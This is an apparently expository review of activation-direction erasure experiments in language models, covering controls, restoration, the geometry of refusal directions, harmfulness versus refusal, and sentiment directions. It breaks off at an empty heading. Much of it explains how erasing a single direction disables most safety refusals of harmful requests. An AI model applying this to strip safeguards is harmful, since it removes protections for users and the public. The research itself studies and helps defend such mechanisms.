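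A stronger version of the edit removed 60 percent of the emotion's words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points, apparently because the model could express the same feeling in other words. It also changed more than half of the answers to unrelated questions. The direction for anger mainly affected closing quotation marks, because the angry examples were full of shouted dialogue, and after the erasure the model expressed the anger in the narration instead. An edit after the last layer can only make particular words less likely, so these results don't show what would happen if a researcher erased an emotion earlier, before the model had turned it into words.

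### The random-direction control

The most common control, erasing a randomly drawn direction, is useful but milder than it looks.

Erasing a random direction from an activation with 4,096 entries typically moves the activation by about 1/64 of its length. By Pythagoras's theorem, the activation's squared coordinates along any 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions add up to its squared length. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so the squared coordinate along it is on average 1/4,096 of that total, or about 0.02 percent. The distance moved is the square root of this share, which gives 1/64 of the length.

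Erasing a refusal direction can remove much more than erasing a random one. Dang and Ngo measured a cosine of 0.32 on harmful requests in Llama-3.2-3B, so erasure removes about 10 percent of the activation's squared length. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, this would be roughly 420 times the average for a random direction. If a large edit changes the behaviour and a tiny edit doesn't, the size of the edit might be the reason.

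Papers sometimes describe the random direction as having "equal norm". This makes it a fair match in activation addition, where the length of the added vector determines how far the activation moves. It doesn't ensure a fair match in erasure, because every direction has length 1 by definition and the size of the change depends on how much of the activation lies along it.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which compares how six models respond to pressure, illustrates both the value and the limits of this control. In one experiment, the model was Llama 3.3 70B, which often asks a clarifying question instead of answering when a request has a mildly unkind premise. The experimenter computed a difference-in-means direction from 50 requests, erased it while the model answered another 50, and then swapped the two sets.

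| Test half | Clarifying questions normally | After erasing the direction | After erasing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Because the same requests appear in every column, the right significance test is McNemar's, which looks only at the requests whose outcome changed. In the first half, the model stopped asking a question on 14 requests and started asking one on 2. If the erasure had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 is

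2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.004

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero, one or two changes in the rarer direction out of 16. In the second half, 18 requests changed in one direction and none in the other, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.000008. Chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

The random erasure hardly changed the number of clarifying questions, but in the two halves, 42 and 44 of the 50 replies differed in wording from the normal ones. The random edit therefore did run and was large enough to affect the text. This doesn't show that the two edits were equally strong. The model always chose its most probable next token, so a small change where two tokens were almost equally probable could alter every word that followed.

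Swapping the halves gave a second direction, computed from different requests. Its cosine with the first was 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees, so the direction in the main experiment is unlikely to be an accident of 50 particular prompts. Regularised regression separated the test requests about equally well, but its two directions had a cosine of only 0.29.

The erased direction may still track something other than the tendency to ask questions. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had never produced these replies, predicted with 72 percent balanced accuracy which requests would lead the large model to ask a question. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the probe on the large model reached 87 percent. The two groups of requests therefore probably differ partly in how ambiguous they are, and erasing a random direction can't test for this.

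If erasing a random direction changes the behaviour, as it did in the smallest Qwen3 model Winninger tested, that is a clear warning that the erasure itself may be producing the change. Finding no change is weaker reassurance than most papers suggest.

### Matched controls

A stricter control matches the original erasure in some respect that might explain the effect, such as its size. To match size, a researcher can choose comparison directions along which activations have equally large coordinates. Such a direction probably carries something the model needs, so erasing it may do damage unrelated to the erasure's size. This control is still the better comparison for testing whether any large erasure would have stopped the behaviour.

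Foo and Lee also erased control directions, which they computed from the same kind of data and with the same formula as the original direction, but without the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. They split harmless requests into two groups, computed the difference between the group averages, and erased that difference. They did this with eight different splits in Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Direction erased in Qwen2.5-Omni | Size of the change in the refusal margin |
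|---|---|
| Random | At most 0.02 |
| Harmless against harmless, average | 0.47 |
| Harmless against harmless, largest | 1.89 |
| Harmful against naturally worded harmless requests | 1.79 |
| Harmful against template-based harmless requests | 7.10 |

The matched control had at least 20 times the effect of a random direction on average. This result was ambiguous under the rule Foo and Lee had set in advance for interpreting the control. The main effect of 7.10 is still far larger than any effect the harmless splits produced, so something about the harmful requests, or about how they differ from the harmless ones, must matter.

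The fourth row is more troubling. The main experiment matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, but the harmless requests came from a fixed set of templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests from another test set, its effect fell by three quarters, to slightly less than the largest effect of a harmless split. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of harmless requests come from different sources, but it suggests that most of the original effect may have come from the form of the requests. Foo and Lee therefore call the direction "refusal-linked" and don't claim that it represents harmfulness. A random control had almost no effect in either version, so it would not have revealed this problem.

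They also rescaled each activation to its original length after the erasure, so the loss of length can't explain the change. In the reverse test, adding the harmful-harmless difference to harmless requests raised the margin by 7.24, while adding random vectors lowered it by 0.24. Random vectors are a fair match for size here, because adding any vector of the same length moves the activation equally far.

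### Restoring what the erasure removed

If an erasure changes behaviour because it removes a particular coordinate, putting the coordinate back should reverse the change. Elazar and colleagues used this logic when they gave BERT back the grammatical labels they had erased. Foo and Lee did it with a single number. For each prompt, they recorded the coordinate where the model was about to start its reply, erased the direction at all positions, and then added the recorded value back at all of them. They measured recovery as

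(margin after restoring − margin after erasure) / (normal margin − margin after erasure)

A value of 0 means restoring did nothing, and 1 means it fully undid the erasure. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the erasure lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, and restoring the coordinate recovered 0.950 of the difference. Restoring a random coordinate recovered 0.000.

Foo and Lee restored the coordinates using one value for the whole prompt, so most positions received a value different from their original one. Restoring the exact value at every position would have proved nothing, because it would have returned the network to its original state. The high recovery suggests that the variation between positions matters little for the margin, and that the edit caused no other damage large enough to affect it.

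The rescue doesn't show why the coordinate matters. Restoring the original value would repair the model even if any value in the usual range would have worked. Setting the coordinate to its average for harmless requests when the model processes harmful ones would show whether the model depends on the higher value that harmful requests normally produce.

### Selectivity

Researchers can also erase the same direction on different inputs to see whether the damage is selective. In one such test, on Llama 3.1 8B, erasing a language's features harmed the model mainly in that language, except when the language was English.

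That experiment also had a control built into the choice of features. *LangFIR* starts from the features that are active in every one of 100 sentences in a language. Many of these respond to punctuation, spaces or other things common to all languages. To remove them, the experimenters generated sequences of random tokens, which belong to no language, and discarded every feature that was also consistently active on those sequences. This eliminated nearly all the candidates and usually left fewer than five features per language. For languages other than English, the strongest remaining feature was highly active on its own language and almost inactive on the other four languages analysed.

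This makes the labels more credible, but it also makes half of the selectivity result less surprising. Erasure can't change an activation whose coordinate is already zero. If a German feature is inactive on Polish text, its coordinate there is probably small, so erasing it was unlikely to harm predictions on Polish much. The damage to German is more informative. To test whether that damage comes from losing information about the language or from losing any highly active feature, a researcher could erase a discarded feature that is equally active on German text. If that worsened predictions just as much, the language label wouldn't explain the damage.

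The same difficulty arises in work on moral concepts. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) computed directions for six moral themes: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, erasing one theme's direction damaged continuations about that theme more than those about the others. The difference ranged from −0.12 to −0.32 over 48 prompts, where a negative number means more damage to the intended theme. Adding a direction shifted the text towards its theme, and larger additions shifted it more.

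Reblitz-Richardson declined to call this causal evidence, because the experiment had no random or matched control and the largest effects of addition came from strengths far outside the model's normal range. That caution seems right. A text about loyalty probably has a larger coordinate along the loyalty direction than a text about fairness does, so erasing that direction removes more from it. This difference in size could produce some of the selectivity even if the model doesn't use the direction to write about loyalty.

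Another part of the same study shows what a better control might look like and how much its design matters. The six moral directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26 in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, which suggests that they share a component. To test whether this component was related to morality, Reblitz-Richardson built six directions for non-moral concepts such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality. Each came from the same number of sentence pairs, with a matched neutral sentence for every example, and a probe could read each of them perfectly at its best layer. The average cosine between these non-moral directions was only 0.013.

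But when the non-moral concepts were all compared with one shared pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. This makes the moral directions look unusually distinct, whereas the first control made them look unusually similar. The first control is the fair comparison, because the moral directions also came from individually matched pairs. Erasure experiments could use the same design by erasing a tense direction, found in the same way, from the texts about loyalty. If this removed as much of each activation as erasing the moral direction but did less damage to the moral content, the case for a causal role would be much stronger.

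## Does refusal depend on one feature, and what is that feature?

A refusal direction can pass all of these controls and still be only one of several features that refusal depends on. It may also be unclear what the direction represents, which could be danger, the decision to decline, or just the words that usually open a refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A model may say that it can't listen to a recording, has no childhood to describe, or needs information the question leaves out. Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues widened the test to 11 categories of prompts from four public test sets. Six categories cover harmful or restricted content, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover things a model can't do, and two cover incomplete or unanswerable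 questions. The last category comes from a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. For Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each category from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 ordinary requests.

In Gemma, the 11 directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92, while those for general harmful requests and incomplete questions had a cosine of only 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain such low similarities, because redrawing the prompts within a category gave directions with an average cosine of at least 0.95.

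The directions might differ because their prompts cover different topics, so the researchers rewrote the prompts behind some of them to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic. They then recomputed the directions and added them to the model's activations. When they turned harmful requests into requests for things a model can't do, refusals on those grounds rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. In three of the other five rewritings, the intended kind of refusal rose by only four to seven replies, and in two it didn't rise at all. The first result is good evidence that the directions reflect more than topic, but the others give little support to the researchers' broader conclusion that the directions mainly reflect the reason for refusing.

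Adding any of the 11 directions at full strength made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in the reason Gemma gave. The directions for things a model can't do made it explain that it was only a program, while the directions for harmful content usually made it object on grounds of safety or ethics.

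The similarity is less impressive than it sounds, because two models that refuse almost everything can't differ much in how often they refuse. When the direction was added more weakly, Gemma refused between 38 and 82 percent of harmless requests, depending on the direction.

### What erasing each direction did

Erasing the directions had much more varied effects. In their main results, Joad and colleagues report that erasing a single-category direction stopped between 0 and 73.5 percent of refusals. Erasing a direction computed from a mix of all 11 categories stopped 87.1 percent in Qwen, 69.5 percent in Llama and 81.1 percent in Gemma. They conclude that the categories share a component, which the mix captures better than any one category.

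The figures in their appendix don't match this description. The 87.1 percent there is for a direction from a single dataset, and the other two figures are the best of five attempts with a filtered version of the mix. The appendix also gives 91.8 percent instead of 73.5. The table uses the appendix figures, which are the percentage of originally refused prompts that the model stopped refusing after the erasure.

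| Source of the erased direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective single category | 91.8 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| WildGuardMix, as one of the 11 categories | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| WildGuardMix, curated sample | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Mix of all categories, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Filtered mix, average of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |

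(The Llama column is less certain, because its prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused.)

The two WildGuardMix rows are the most informative because both directions come from the same public collection of harmful and harmless requests, yet one stopped 1.8 percent of Gemma's refusals and the other 75.8 percent. Redrawing the sample for the plain mix gave results from 16.8 to 63.8 percent on Qwen. A weak result from one category's direction may therefore depend more on the 32 prompts used to find that direction than on how the model refuses.

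Joad and colleagues also report that erasing a "safety-derived" direction almost eliminates safety refusals. In Gemma, it left between 0 and 15 percent of refusals in the six categories of harmful or restricted content, and between 34 and 45 percent in the four categories of impossible or unclear requests. This must be a different direction from the one whose erasure stopped only 1.8 percent of refusals. The curated WildGuardMix direction is a plausible candidate, since erasing it stopped 95.7 percent of Gemma's content-policy refusals. But it stopped only 25 percent of the refusals of impossible or unclear requests, compared with at least 55 percent for the safety-derived direction. In both results, a direction found from harmful requests accounts for refusals of harmful requests much better than for other refusals.

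### Why adding and erasing can disagree

Geometry explains part of the contrast between addition and erasure. Suppose refusal depends on the coordinate along a shared direction s, and one category's direction d has a cosine of 0.5 with s. Adding 2d raises the coordinate along s by 1, the same as adding s. A researcher who adds enough of d can therefore produce as much refusal as with s.

A researcher can't strengthen an erasure in the same way. If a request's activation is 4s and the cosine between s and d is 0.5, its coordinate along d is 2. Erasing d then lowers the coordinate along s by 2 × 0.5 = 1, from 4 to 3. In general, the erasure removes a share of the coordinate along s equal to the square of the cosine, which is 25 percent for a cosine of 0.5 and 81 percent for 0.9.

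This also gives a way to test the idea of a common component. If each category's direction were an equal mix of s and its own part, perpendicular to s and to the other categories' parts, any two directions would have a cosine of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues found. Erasing one direction would remove half of the coordinate along s. Averaging all 11 would largely cancel the individual parts, so erasing the average would remove 11/12 of that coordinate. The mixed direction should therefore beat every single-category direction. Of the three models, only Gemma fits this prediction, and it does so clearly, at 45.8 percent against 14.1 at most. The best single category did better than the mixed direction in Qwen and slightly better in Llama.

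Joad and colleagues looked for the common component more directly by splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered prompts, and kept the top 1,000. At each of the three depths they examined, almost 900 features were on all 11 lists. A smaller number appeared on only one or a few lists and matched particular styles or subjects, such as short expressions of confusion or legal disclaimers. When the researchers averaged the directions of a category's ten highest-ranked features and added the average, refusals rose much as before. Randomly chosen features had a far weaker effect.

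Refusals of different kinds probably share features, with extra ones that affect the form of the reply. But the overlap may look larger than it is, because 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison. A feature that is rarely active on that pool can rank highly for all 10. The meaning of the shared features is also uncertain. In one set of prompts, a language model labelled one of them as a sign of requests to write harmful public messages. In another, it labelled the same feature as a sign of requests for a medium the model can't produce.

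### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions by gradient descent instead of computing them from averages, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. The training rewarded a direction if erasing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and erasing it left replies to harmless requests unchanged. Across seven models, erasing the trained directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 for difference-in-means directions. Some of the TruthfulQA losses in the original refusal experiment may therefore have come from erasing other features in the mean difference rather than from the loss of refusal.

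Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for regions of effective directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of several perpendicular directions with no negative weights. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and erased them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the worst directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones supported higher-dimensional cones.

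Refusal has five perpendicular directions, yet erasing just one of them stops it. This is what happens if the directions contribute to a total that has to pass a threshold. Suppose a model refuses when a + b > 1.5, and both are 1 on a harmful request. Erasing either a or b lowers the total to 1. Erasing the direction (0.6, 0.8), which lies between them, changes (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12), with a total of 0.04. Erasing any other direction between the two axes also stops the refusal. If either a or b had been enough on its own, erasing only one of them would not have stopped the refusal.

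The example also shows that a cone doesn't prove that refusal depends on several separate things, because this model's decision depends on a single quantity, a + b, which has its own direction. A five-dimensional cone could also arise from a single deciding direction. If the cone's five starting directions were all equally aligned with that direction, erasing any one of them would remove a fifth of the coordinate along it. This explains the cone only if losing a fifth is enough to stop the model refusing. In Llama-3.2-3B, most replies still opened with a refusal after an erasure that closed about half of the gap to the harmless average. This result makes a single deciding direction less plausible for the largest cones, though the comparison is loose because that erasure came after the last layer.

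### Independent directions

Erasing one direction doesn't immediately change the model's activation along a perpendicular direction, but later layers can connect the two. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and erased each in turn. In later layers, each erasure also weakened the activation along the other direction. The two directions may therefore be parts of the same process.

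The researchers proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if erasing either one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer. When they trained with this requirement, they still found several effective directions in each model. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but they report that all worked significantly better than random ones.

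In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions at once stopped more refusals, and erasing four or more stopped more than erasing the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. The independent directions therefore seem to contribute to refusal in different ways. The researchers also found text that lowered the model's activation along one of the independent directions when appended to a harmful request, so the model's ordinary processing of an input can change its activation along that direction.

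In the example above, a and b would also count as independent, because erasing one doesn't change the other, even though both contribute to the same total. Wollschläger and colleagues found separate contributions to refusal, which is a weaker result than finding separate mechanisms that could each produce it. They also trained all the directions to produce the same target replies, which they had generated by intervening on the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how different the directions could be.

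### The case for a single direction

The single-direction view is strongest as a claim about harmful requests. Several categories in Joad and colleagues' study are hardly refusals in this sense. Asking what an incomplete question refers to is a way of helping, and nobody had claimed that erasing the refusal direction would stop it. In the content-policy categories, which range from hate speech to unqualified advice, erasing the curated direction stopped 95.7 percent of refusals in Gemma, 92.4 percent in Qwen and 64.5 percent in Llama. That direction came from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in one dataset.

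Refusal may still depend on one feature, even though other single-category directions give weak results. Those directions could be poor estimates of that feature, since ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the right one removes only a quarter of the relevant coordinate. Cones are also compatible with a single feature, because many directions can lower the same quantity that decides whether the model refuses.

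However, accepting this defence means giving up the claim that one direction accounts for everything a model declines to do. The defence also doesn't explain Llama-2's behaviour with its system prompt, or why erasing five directions in Qwen3 8B had a far larger effect than erasing one. The remaining view is that, in many chat models, refusals of harmful requests pass through a narrow stage that erasing one well-chosen direction can disrupt. That stage may have several inputs, and some models have other ways of refusing.

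### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmfulness separately from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. They tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

The researchers compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations just before the reply. Between the two, the model reads a few markers that close the user's message and open its own. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model later answered had activations closer, on average, to those of other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it later refused had activations closer to those of other harmless ones. Just before the reply, activations were instead closer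 to those of requests that got the same response, whether an answer or a refusal. This suggests that the model represents harmfulness first and refusal later. When the researchers left out the markers, the models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 15 to 37 percentage points, which suggests that processing at the markers normally contributes to refusal.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first set of activations and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could cause refusals. In Llama-3, refusal rates reached 94 percent with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

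Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task on which the two would have opposite effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model that treats the request as harmful should now answer affirmatively. The table shows the general pattern in Qwen2.

| Request | Normal answer | Shift along the harmfulness direction | Shift along the refusal direction |
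|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Adding it leads to "Certainly" | Adding it leaves "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtracting it leads to "No" | Subtracting it leaves "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" when asked whether a request is harmful, so the direction can't simply promote particular words. A change in how the model represents the request explains both effects. The refusal direction didn't change the judgment in either row. When the researchers subtracted it on harmless requests, the model tended to answer yes, which meant calling them harmful. This makes sense if the direction affects whether the reply is positive or negative, regardless of what the reply implies about the request.

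The harmfulness directions also differed more between types of harm than the refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other types, while the refusal direction for the same type had an average of 0.89 with the other refusal directions. The similarity between refusal directions agrees with Joad and colleagues' results better than their low cosines suggest. Their directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics had cosines between 0.81 and 0.92, and the low values mostly came from comparing harmful requests with unclear or impossible ones.

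### How separate are they?

Zhao and colleagues call the model's position along the harmfulness measure its "belief", and they argue that a model can answer a request it internally regards as harmful. Their figures support this much better for Llama-2 than for Llama-3 or Qwen2. They classified each request as harmful or harmless by which group its activations were closer to. This method identified 93.9 percent of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had answered, but only 59.3 percent for Llama-3 and 54.6 percent for Qwen2. The answered requests may have been milder or more ambiguous than the refused ones, but in Llama-3 and Qwen2 the method classified more than 40 percent of them as harmless.

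*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives stronger evidence against a clean separation between harmfulness and refusal. It follows Zhao and colleagues in computing a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the reply, and finds that readings along the two rise and fall together. On the refusal direction, answered requests averaged 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations above ordinary harmless text, and refused ones 6.3 to 8.3. The harmfulness direction separated refused from answered requests in the same way. However, the study computed both directions by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues computed the refusal direction by comparing refused requests with accepted ones, which should make the two features easier to tell apart.

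Two features can also move together because one causes the other. Zhang and Sun (2026), whose result Joad and colleagues summarise, split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for refusing. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces a similar sequence through the network's components. Changing the output of earlier attention steps shifted the model's tendency to refuse, but the shift became much smaller when the experimenters restored the original outputs of the later MLPs. We would expect this if attention carries information about harm and the MLPs turn it into refusal. In such a network, the harm and refusal readings would normally agree, but intervening on the later step would leave the earlier one intact.

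### Danger, declining or opening words

Some evidence suggests that the refusal direction represents danger. Base models already have higher coordinates along it on harmful prompts, and adding it made Gemma 7B claim that yoga is dangerous. The yoga example would also fit a direction that represents only the decision to decline, because a model that has started to refuse has to give some reason, and danger is the reason it gives most often in training.

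Erasure gives more direct evidence. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that erasing the refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B lowered the refusal rate from 25 percent to zero. The model's score on moral judgments was 0.73 with the erasure and 0.75 without it. Like the reversed question in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, this counts against the idea that the direction holds the model's general assessment of a request. If it did, erasing it should have damaged the model's moral judgments.

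The same study suggests that harm influences refusal in OLMo-3 in a way that broader moral content doesn't. It patched parts of the activation between 42 pairs of matched requests, first along a single direction for harm and then along a wider set of directions for moral content. Widening the patch increased its effect on moral judgments, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what the harm direction alone had produced. About three quarters of the causal influence on refusal lay outside all of these directions and remains unidentified.

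The decision to decline is harder to separate from the opening words of the reply. Researchers usually compute the direction just before the first word because, according to *COSMIC* (2025), activations at that point contain less about the concepts in the request and more about the coming output. A direction computed there could easily track whether the reply is about to begin with "I'm sorry". Zhao and colleagues' experiment fits this reading too, because "No" is a negative opening even when it isn't a refusal.

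The direction can't stand only for a stock phrase, because Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama-3 8B could still repeat one on request. In Gemma-2-9B, erasing the direction after the last layer changed the first word, but many replies still deflected the request, so changing the opening did not always change the decision. Erasing the direction throughout the network usually has a larger effect, and many models then give a full answer. For those models, the best-supported reading is that the direction tracks a tendency to decline, which forms after the model has detected harm and before it produces the words of its reply. A stricter test would instruct the model to open every reply with the same neutral sentence and check whether erasing the direction still changes what follows.

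### What training contributes

Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of OLMo-3, so *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares directions at different stages of training. The directions for moral content were already close to their final form early in pretraining, with a cosine of 0.869, and reached 0.999 by the end. The first stage of later training rotated them by about 40 degrees, and the remaining stages left them there. Later training built most of the refusal direction, since its cosine with the corresponding direction in the base model was only 0.155. That is still above 0.070, which a matched random comparison would rarely exceed.

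This is compatible with the finding that base models' activations line up more with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The base model has a weak precursor of that direction, which training then develops. For example, if activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 units along the base model's own direction, a cosine of 0.155 between the two directions still gives a difference of about 1.6 units along the chat model's direction.

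*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* finds the same division of labour in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Attention outputs already carried signals of harmfulness in the base models. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs pushed more strongly towards refusal on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64 percent of this push in the chat models, up from 23 percent in the base models.

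Training can also remove refusal without removing the representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models started to accept new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of those requests were almost as close to the harmful group as before.

If models learn the link between harm and refusal in training, different training could produce a different link, and the single-direction result describes the models researchers tested rather than refusal in general. The link does seem to vary between models. When *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* repeated its analysis on other model families, refusal in Llama-3.1 8B depended on broad moral content, not just harm. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear. In GPT-OSS-20B, refusal depended on harm, but reasoning in the chain of thought could make the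 model refuse or stop it from refusing.

These families differ in architecture, data and size as well as in safety training, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. A cleaner experiment would give one base model several kinds of safety training and erase a direction from each version. According to Joad and colleagues, Kim and Kim (2026) found that models trained on reasons for refusing, instead of stock phrases, refused fewer harmless requests and remained as safe. These models would be good candidates for erasure, because a refusal that follows from stated reasons might depend on more than one direction.

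*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* suggests that refusal is easy to erase when it depends on little of what the model represents, but leaves open whether broadening that basis would make refusal more robust. The Llama results give some reason to doubt that it would, because refusal in Llama-3.1 8B has a broad basis, yet erasing one direction removed nearly all refusals in the closely related Llama-3 8B. A decision to refuse can depend on many features and still pass through a single direction before it affects the output.

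## What do erasures of truth and sentiment directions show?

When a model loses the tendency to refuse, it usually answers, because answering is its default. Sentiment and truth each have two poles, neither of which is a default. Suppose a model represents sentiment as one coordinate that is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. If an erasure moves that coordinate to a neutral value, the model should become indifferent between the two answers rather than start calling good reviews bad.

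A model that has lost all information about sentiment will often repeat one answer instead of varying at random. In an invented example, a model answers "positive" when t + b is above zero, where t is the sentiment coordinate and b is a constant preference for one of the two words. If t is 2 for good reviews and −2 for bad ones, and b is 0.5, the sums are 2.5 and −1.5, so the model gets both right. The erasure sets t to 0, which makes the sum 0.5 for every review. The model then answers "positive" every time and gets half of a balanced test set right. If its accuracy fell well below 50 percent on a balanced set, the erasure must have done something else, such as reversing the feature.

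### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues ran the main sentiment experiments on GPT-2 small and two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. These models only continue text and are not chat models, so the researchers posed the task as an unfinished text, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", and compared the models' scores for positive and negative next words.

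They computed a direction from the adjectives in such made-up reviews in five ways: difference-in-means, logistic regression, principal component analysis, distributed alignment search and k-means. K-means sorts activations into two clusters without using labels, and the direction is the line between the cluster centres.

To test each direction, they swapped the coordinates of a positive and a negative review along it at one layer, and counted how often the model's preferred answer flipped. They did this on made-up reviews with new adjectives and on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labelled film reviews. The table gives each method's best result across layers.

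| Method | Cosine with the distributed alignment direction (GPT-2 small) | Made-up reviews flipped, % (Pythia-1.4B) | Real reviews flipped, % (Pythia-1.4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 1.00 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.87 | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.80 | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| K-means | 0.73 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
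| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Tigges and colleagues take the high cosines to mean that all five methods approximate the same direction, and they say their results were very similar whichever method they used. The second claim is roughly true of the made-up reviews. But the choice of method clearly mattered on real reviews, where distributed alignment search flipped at least three times as many answers as any other method. The cosines and the flips come from different models, so the table can't show that equally similar directions had such unequal effects.

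Distributed alignment search is expected to have the largest effect, because it is trained to produce one. But the direction it found in made-up reviews with a fixed sentence pattern also worked on real reviews, so it probably does not fit only that pattern. Training two or three dimensions instead of one lowered the share of real reviews flipped to 49.0 and 39.4 percent, respectively, probably because the extra dimensions fit peculiarities of the made-up reviews.

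The direction also tracks more than the sentiment of single words. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the researchers measured the coordinate along this direction at the negated word through the layers of GPT-2 small. The coordinate switched from one sentiment to the other between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100 percent of the examples, depending on the method. By the later layers, the coordinate at "doubt" reflected the meaning of the phrase.

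A single direction doesn't carry all the sentiment information GPT-2 small uses. The researchers identified the attention heads it uses for the made-up reviews. Patching everything those heads passed on from the adjective and the verb flipped 97 percent of the answers, while patching only the component along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3 percent.

### Erasing sentiment in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues tested erasure on Pythia-2.8B, using Treebank reviews that contained at least one comma. They kept only the reviews the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100 percent. Then they erased the directions found by distributed alignment search at every token and layer. Accuracy fell to 62 percent, and the average gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers shrank by 71 percent. Erasing random directions changed both measures by less than 1 percent.

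Random guessing would be right half the time, so the model's accuracy was 50 points above chance. The erasure removed 38 of those points, or 76 percent. These figures are from the 2023 preprint. The calculation assumes equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If 60 percent of the reviews were positive, a model that always answered "positive" would score 60 percent, and the erasure would have removed 38 of the 40 points above that baseline, or 95 percent.

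Some information about sentiment probably survived, because the right answer kept 29 percent of its original average lead. A constant preference for one word would not explain this on a balanced set, because it would increase the lead on half the reviews and reduce it equally on the other half.

Accuracy fell most of the way to 50 percent and no further, which fits a feature with two poles. It is less clear why accuracy stayed 12 points above 50 percent. The directions came from made-up reviews and may be slightly wrong for real ones, which would leave part of the feature in place. Sentiment may also lie partly along other directions. Later layers may have rebuilt it, but only along other directions, because the researchers erased the original ones at every layer.

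Tigges and colleagues also asked whether they had found a single direction running from negative to positive, or the difference between separate "positive" and "negative" directions. They argue that these can be two descriptions of the same thing. GPT-2 and Pythia also have a direction, v, for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative. If s is the sentiment direction, v + s represents positive sentiment and v − s represents negative sentiment. Erasing s turns both into v, so later layers still receive the information that a review is emotional, but not whether the reviewer liked the film.

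### What the commas add

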